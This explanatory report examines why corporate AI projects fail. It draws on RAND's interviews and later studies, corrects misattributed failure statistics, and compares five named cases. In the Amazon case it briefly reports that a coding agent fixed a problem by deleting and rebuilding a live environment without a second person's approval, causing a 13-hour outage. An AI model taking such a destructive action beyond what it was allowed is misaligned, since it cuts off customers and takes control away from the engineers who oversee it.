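Even an accurate failure rate doesn't explain why a particular project failed, so researchers usually ask people who worked on it. The best-known study of this kind is RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024). RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers who had built AI models in companies or universities. The findings therefore apply better to companies that build their own systems than to those that buy a subscription to an assistant.

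### What RAND's 84 and 80 per cent refer to

RAND's interviews pointed to five causes of failure. Leaders chose the wrong problem or explained it badly, the data were poor, engineers chased new technology for its own sake, companies spent too little on the systems needed to run a model, or the problem was beyond what AI could do. The last cause is probably the most out of date, because current models can do many things that were impossible at the time.

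*Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of RAND's industry interviewees named leadership problems as the primary cause of failure. About 50 of RAND's 65 interviewees came from industry, so this is roughly 42 people. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most interviewees were engineers. Managers might have blamed leaders less.

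The figure counts people, but many writers treat it as a count of projects. An article on Dataconomy says that 84 per cent of AI failures "are leadership-driven, not technical", and McClure and Gerdau make the same slip later in their own paper. The difference can be large. Suppose 84 per cent of engineers blame leaders for six in ten of the failures they have seen, and the rest blame them for two in ten. Leaders would then be responsible for about 54 per cent of failures. (A second 84 per cent adds to the confusion. TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* credits RAND with finding that 84 per cent of business leaders expect AI to have a significant impact on their organisation.)

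RAND's report states that "by some estimates" more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND did not measure the rate itself, although people credit the figure to it. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* correctly attributes the figure to earlier research, but the headline of *AI Apocalypse*, a trade blog's summary, presents it as RAND's own finding.

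The estimate appears to come from *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022), a Fortune column about the chief executive of an AI software company. Kahn wrote that business leaders in several recent surveys had put the failure rate at between 83 and 92 per cent, but didn't name the surveys, so the estimate can't be traced further. Kahn also didn't give a rate for other IT projects, so the claim that AI projects fail twice as often must come from somewhere else.

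Similar figures were already circulating. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022) cites a claim that 87 per cent of data science projects never reach production, and a Gartner forecast that 80 per cent of analytics insights would fail to deliver business outcomes by 2022. The 80 per cent failure figure is therefore a mixture of opinions and predictions that predate ChatGPT, and it is almost no help in estimating how often a company's coding agents will disappoint it in 2026.

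RAND's interviews are more useful for understanding how a project goes wrong. Readers can combine them with later studies to trace a bad decision to its result.

### The wrong problem

A company that wants more sales may ask its engineers for a model that predicts which prospects will buy, without telling them that the goal is more sales. The engineers judge the model by how often its predictions are right, and it can score well by picking only the safest prospects. If calling all 1,000 prospects brings 100 sales and calling only the model's top 100 brings 40, the success rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent but sales fall by more than half. Kahn describes how this can get worse when the company trains the next version only on the customers it won, because the list of prospects keeps shrinking.

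Sometimes a technically good answer doesn't fit the rest of the business. McClure and Gerdau describe how General Motors used AI software to design a seat bracket that was 40 per cent lighter and 20 per cent stronger than the original. The company never put the part into production because its supply chain was built for stamped steel and could not make the new shape. Talking to the people who buy and make the parts might have revealed this before anyone designed a bracket.

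Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* also finds that much of the trouble arises in early dealings between developers and other employees. Projects did better when someone clearly owned them and the work was uniform. One tool could not serve a chain whose stores varied a lot. UQ Business School's *Question the hype* reviews published accounts of failed data science projects and finds that one of the two biggest causes was not establishing that the organisation needed the project.

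Leaders can also choose a good problem and then abandon it. One of RAND's interviewees said that models are often delivered as "50 percent of what they could have been" because priorities have changed. RAND advises leaders to commit each team to one problem for at least a year. The team can still adopt better models, which arrive every few months, while working on the same problem.

### Missing data and context

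A weekly report that adds up sales by region can't train a model to predict what an individual customer will buy, but executives who receive one may believe they have good data. In *AI Apocalypse*, RAND's interviewees described old datasets that companies had collected for legal compliance or routine logging, and high turnover among the data engineers who knew how to use them. When those engineers leave, their replacements have to work out again what each column means, and the project becomes late and expensive before anyone has tested the model.

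Companies that buy an assistant don't have to train it, but they still have to give it context. For *Between Policy and Practice* (2026), Neumann, Bischof and colleagues interviewed 17 people at three German organisations between March and May 2025: a carmaker's software site with about 450 staff, a software firm with about 150, and a consultancy with eight. Developers at the carmaker said that it took a long time to explain enough of their work to the assistant, and that they got generic answers when their requests were incomplete.

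Data protection rules can make this worse. If a company buys an approved assistant but forbids staff to give it real customer data or sensitive code, the assistant has to work from vague descriptions and its answers aren't much use. Neumann and colleagues found that such restrictions could make licensed tools impractical. Staff then give up on the assistant or turn to personal accounts that nobody monitors, so the company's data may still end up in an unsafe tool.

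### Rules that staff don't know or can't follow

At the German software firm, staff may use AI-generated content only after two authorised people have independently reviewed it and approved it by email. If a developer used ten AI suggestions a day and each review took five minutes, the rule would take up 100 minutes of colleagues' time a day, which is probably more than the assistant saves. Neumann and colleagues call the rule unworkable. They don't report how often staff obeyed it, but the most used AI tool at the firm was ChatGPT, which the firm had not approved.

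The carmaker had not approved ChatGPT either. Developers had an informal agreement that they used it in their "private time", though several interviewees said they used a paid version for work. The consultancy had hardly any formal rules, and its staff relied on their own judgement. Strict rules, slow approval and a lack of formal rules all left employees to decide for themselves what was safe.

None of the three organisations gave staff practical training in using AI. The software firm promised at least two sessions a year in its policy, but interviewees either didn't know about them or said the sessions covered only the policy itself.

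It would be easy to conclude that unclear rules stop people from using AI. Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, gives some reason to doubt this. The study covers 98 interviews across eleven teams at one software organisation between July and September 2026. In the ten teams that answered the same questions, the share of frequent users ranged from one person in five to five in seven. These groups are tiny, but across all 65 interviews that used the standard form, uncertainty about the rules was almost universal:

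| Answer about the AI policy | Less frequent users | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of any policy, or unclear on details | 28 | 31 |
| Aware of the policy and follows it | 1 | 5 |

Frequent users were nearly as uncertain as everyone else, so uncertainty alone can't explain who used AI. Five of the six people who knew the policy were frequent users. This might mean that clear rules encourage use or that frequent users look up the rules, but with so few people it could also be chance.

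The question also had no option for people who knew the policy and broke it. A fellow employee conducted every interview, so anyone who had knowingly broken the policy had good reason to say that the details were unclear. Verì couldn't establish whether the organisation had a policy at all. The study therefore provides good evidence that people will use AI heavily without knowing the rules, but little about what better rules would change.

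### Targets without time to learn

Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, asked why developers in the same team use the same tool so differently. They interviewed 54 developers, matched in 27 pairs, at a large software company. The two members of each pair had the same manager, seniority and main programming language, but one used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over about two months, the typical frequent user used it on 33 days and the typical infrequent user on 5.5.

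Frequent users tended to treat Copilot as a colleague whose work they had to guide. When it failed, they split the task into smaller parts or explained it again. Infrequent users were more likely to treat it as a feature that either worked or didn't. One asked it to make similar edits to 15 files, got some errors and went back to doing the job by hand.

Pressure from managers could make AI tools harder to learn, a problem Miller and colleagues call the "productivity pressure paradox". Managers expect more from developers who have an AI tool, so they tighten deadlines. Developers then have no time to learn the tool and go back to familiar methods, and the extra output doesn't arrive. One participant called it a "chicken or egg problem", because developers had to give up productive time now to become more productive later.

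A short deadline can make it sensible not to learn a new AI tool. If a developer needs 20 hours to become good with a tool that then saves one hour a week, recovering that time takes 20 weeks. A developer judged on the next 13 weeks would do better to ignore the tool, even though learning it would save the company time over a full year.

The paradox is a plausible mechanism, but the interviews don't measure how much it reduces output. Every pair included a frequent Copilot user with the same manager as the infrequent one, so pressure doesn't affect everyone equally. The study counted only Copilot use, so a heavy user of another AI tool could look like an infrequent user. Ambitious targets don't always backfire. The customer-support company that doubled its pull requests had one, but it also encouraged experiments.

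Developers found it more useful to watch a teammate do one of the team's regular jobs with the tool than to attend meetings about AI. One developer sometimes had more than ten such meetings in the calendar in a week and felt like attending none of them, so more training may not help. Some also had official learning days, and one had set aside a day to try the tool. Miller and colleagues recommend regular demonstrations and protected time, both of which are cheap, but they did not test whether either raises output.

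### Rewards for volume

A company that gives people time to learn may still reward them for the wrong thing. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Position* that AI will appear to raise productivity a lot if an organisation measures outputs that AI produces easily, such as documents or rewritten code. Suppose a consulting team has a target of ten reports a month and can write 20 with an AI assistant. The team looks twice as productive, but if clients have time to read only ten, the other ten have no value and someone still has to check them.

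Competition between colleagues adds to the pressure. If a manager ranks staff by output, anyone who doesn't use AI to produce more may fall behind, even when the whole team would be better off writing less. Cho and colleagues argue this but have not measured it. Developers at the customer-support company don't seem to have inflated their counts, but people can meet a volume target honestly and still create too much work for everyone else.

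*At What Cost?* (2026), a paper on software developers' well-being, adds that productivity measures rarely include the mental effort of supervising AI. It describes organisations that raise expectations while cutting staff and entry-level jobs. The remaining staff then have more output to check and fewer colleagues to help.

### Workslop

When someone passes on AI output without checking it, the recipient has to check it. In the Harvard Business Review article *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. If an employee saves an hour by letting an assistant write a project plan, and the colleague who receives it spends two hours working out what is missing, the company has lost an hour, even though the employee's own records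 show only the hour saved.

The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time American office workers. About 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. They estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000.

That works out at about $900 a year per employee, or around 1 per cent of a $90,000 annual employment cost. "Destroying productivity" is therefore too strong. But many executives report gains from AI of a similar size or smaller, so a 1 per cent loss could greatly affect whether the technology pays for itself.

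These findings depend on people's memory and their guesses about what a colleague had used AI for. The survey doesn't show how much time the same people used to spend on bad documents colleagues had written without AI. BetterUp, the coaching company whose researchers led the work with Stanford's Social Media Lab, sells services to employers with problems like this one.

Developers describe much the same thing. In *From Gains to Strains* (2025), one participant complained of spending far more time than before editing colleagues' writing and checking their claims. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a participant resented spending longer reviewing a colleague's document than the colleague seemed to have spent on it. An identical remark about AI writing too many wordy tests appears in both papers, so they probably share some participants and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

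A company can shift the work of checking documents from reviewers back to authors. It might require authors to state which claims they have checked, or let reviewers return a long document unread if it has no summary. Such rules require little money or effort, but nobody in these studies tested them.

### Five documented cases

Reports on named organisations give more detail about a decision and what followed. The table compares three troubled rollouts and two successes. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published its own figures, and its chief executive discussed the problems with Bloomberg in May 2025. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the Finance Sector Union gave competing accounts of a dispute in the summer of 2025. The Financial Times reported the Amazon case in February 2026, citing unnamed people, and Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the cause. The accounts of the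 two successes come from *One Developer Is All You Need*, about a project at the Brazilian bank Itaú, and *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025).

| Organisation | Workload | Decision | Main measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Customer service by chat | Let AI handle most chats and rely on fewer people | Chats handled, speed and cost | Quality fell, and Klarna began recruiting people again | The company and its chief executive |
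| Commonwealth Bank | Customer service by phone | Cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot | Calls avoided | The bank cancelled the cuts and apologised | The bank and the union |
| Amazon Web Services | Changes to a live cloud system | Let a coding agent make changes without a second person's approval | Not reported | A 13-hour interruption to one service | Unnamed people, with a reply from Amazon |
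| Itaú | A digital signature service connected to older systems | Give one engineer and several AI agents a four-person project | Features, tests and defects | Five features in half the planned time | The bank's own staff, with two outside researchers |
| Google | Repetitive changes across a large existing codebase | Let a model write most of the edits | Share of edits written by AI, and time taken | About half the usual time, by the developers' estimate | Google's own staff |

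#### Klarna

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, had done the work of 700 full-time agents, and had satisfied customers as well as human agents did. Fifteen months later, its chief executive said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered.

An average satisfaction score can hide this sort of problem. Suppose nine chats in ten are simple and the rest are difficult, such as those about a disputed payment or a stolen card. If AI raises satisfaction with the simple chats from 85 to 88 per cent and lowers it for the difficult ones from 80 to 50, the average falls only from 84.5 to 84.2. Klarna didn't publish figures that would show whether this happened.

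Klarna kept its AI assistant after the new hiring, and by late 2025 the company said the assistant did the work of more than 850 agents. Klarna did change its mind about whether customers should always be able to reach a person, but the many headlines that described the hiring as a retreat from AI overstated the change.

#### Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank said that its voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. After the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the 45 jobs it had declared redundant were not.

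The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week should have raised doubts. That is about 44 calls a week for each of the 45 staff, or nine a day. If staff spent 30 hours a week on calls, each call would have had to last about 40 minutes for the bot to replace all 45. The jobs may have included other work, but then fewer calls would not have made them unnecessary. The bank could have waited a few months, compared total calls and waiting times with the previous year's, and reduced its staff as people left.

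#### Amazon

According to the Financial Times, Amazon's engineers let its coding agent Kiro fix a problem in December 2025, and the agent's fix was to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It stressed that the resulting interruption affected only one service in one region.

Even if Amazon is right about the cause, an agent had enough access to take down a live service without anyone else's approval. Amazon then required a second person to review this kind of access. The German software firm requires extra approval for every piece of AI output, however trivial, but approval makes much more sense where a mistake can cut off customers for 13 hours.

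#### Itaú

Before coding began on the Itaú project, the engineer gave the agents information about the business, an outside supplier's system and the project's nine code repositories. The engineer and the agents then wrote detailed specifications that listed the tests each feature had to pass and the files the agents must not touch. The engineer closely supervised the code for business rules but let an agent work alone on routine infrastructure. Every feature had to pass security scans and all its tests before it could go ahead. People carried out the final checks and found one defect before release, and none appeared afterwards.

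The engineer spent most of the first three weeks on setup and completed no features in that time. A manager who judged the project after one sprint would have considered it a failure. Undocumented behaviour in old systems was the most common cause of rework, and fixing the resulting code took more effort than writing a fuller specification would have.

The headline result needs some caution. The project took three sprints instead of the six in the plan, but the same team had previously delivered four or five features in four sprints. At that rate, five features would have taken between four and five sprints, so the time saved was between 25 and 40 per cent, not half. The saving in labour is more impressive, since one engineer did in three sprints what would have taken four people at least four. (The paper also describes a fall from 8.93 to 2.2 hours per unit of work as a 51 per cent reduction,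 when it is 75 per cent.)

Much of the code was also new, although it had to work with older systems, so the project is weak evidence that one person with AI agents could rewrite a bank's old core system. The time from starting a piece of work to finishing it stayed between 15 and 20 days, even though output per hour rose fivefold. The researchers attribute the unchanged completion time to fixed testing windows, accessibility approvals and handovers.

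The engineer had eight years' experience, four of them at the bank, and could recognise bad output that a newcomer might have accepted. But if the engineer had left, nobody else would have understood the whole product. The researchers suggest that two engineers with a part-time product specialist would be safer, though they haven't tried it.

#### Google

Google's project suited AI better than most work on old code does. Developers had to make similar edits in thousands of places to change how programs stored certain identification numbers. Software found the likely places, a model proposed the edits, and automated builds and tests rejected many of the bad ones before people reviewed the rest. Three developers made 595 sets of changes over a year, and AI wrote about 69 per cent of the individual edits. The count of edits is more reliable than the developers' estimate of the time saved, but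 it doesn't show how long each edit took to check.

### How cases become public

A well-documented case can show that a mechanism is real. Commonwealth Bank did plan to cut jobs on the basis of a misleading measure, and the Itaú engineer did deliver a working product with AI agents, but neither case shows how often such things happen. If 10,000 companies used AI in customer service and only 1 per cent regretted it, that would still be 100 companies, enough for a news article every few days for a year.

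The failures that reach the news are also unusual. Commonwealth Bank's mistake became public because the staff had a union and a tribunal heard the dispute. Klarna's chief executive had promoted the company's AI so heavily that any change of course was news. A firm that lets 200 unused subscriptions lapse will probably never appear in an article, though this may be a much more common way for a rollout to fail. Accounts of successes often come from the people who ran the project, and few employers would let staff publish an equally detailed account of a failure.

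Hindsight affects interviews as well. Once a project has failed, people can easily say that the leaders chose the wrong problem, since a better choice would presumably have worked. If the Itaú project had failed, giving one engineer a four-person job might now be a standard example of reckless management. Interviewers could reduce this bias by asking people at the start of a project what they expect to go wrong, then comparing their answers with what happened. They would also need to choose the projects before anyone knew the results and follow all of them, including the uneventful ones.
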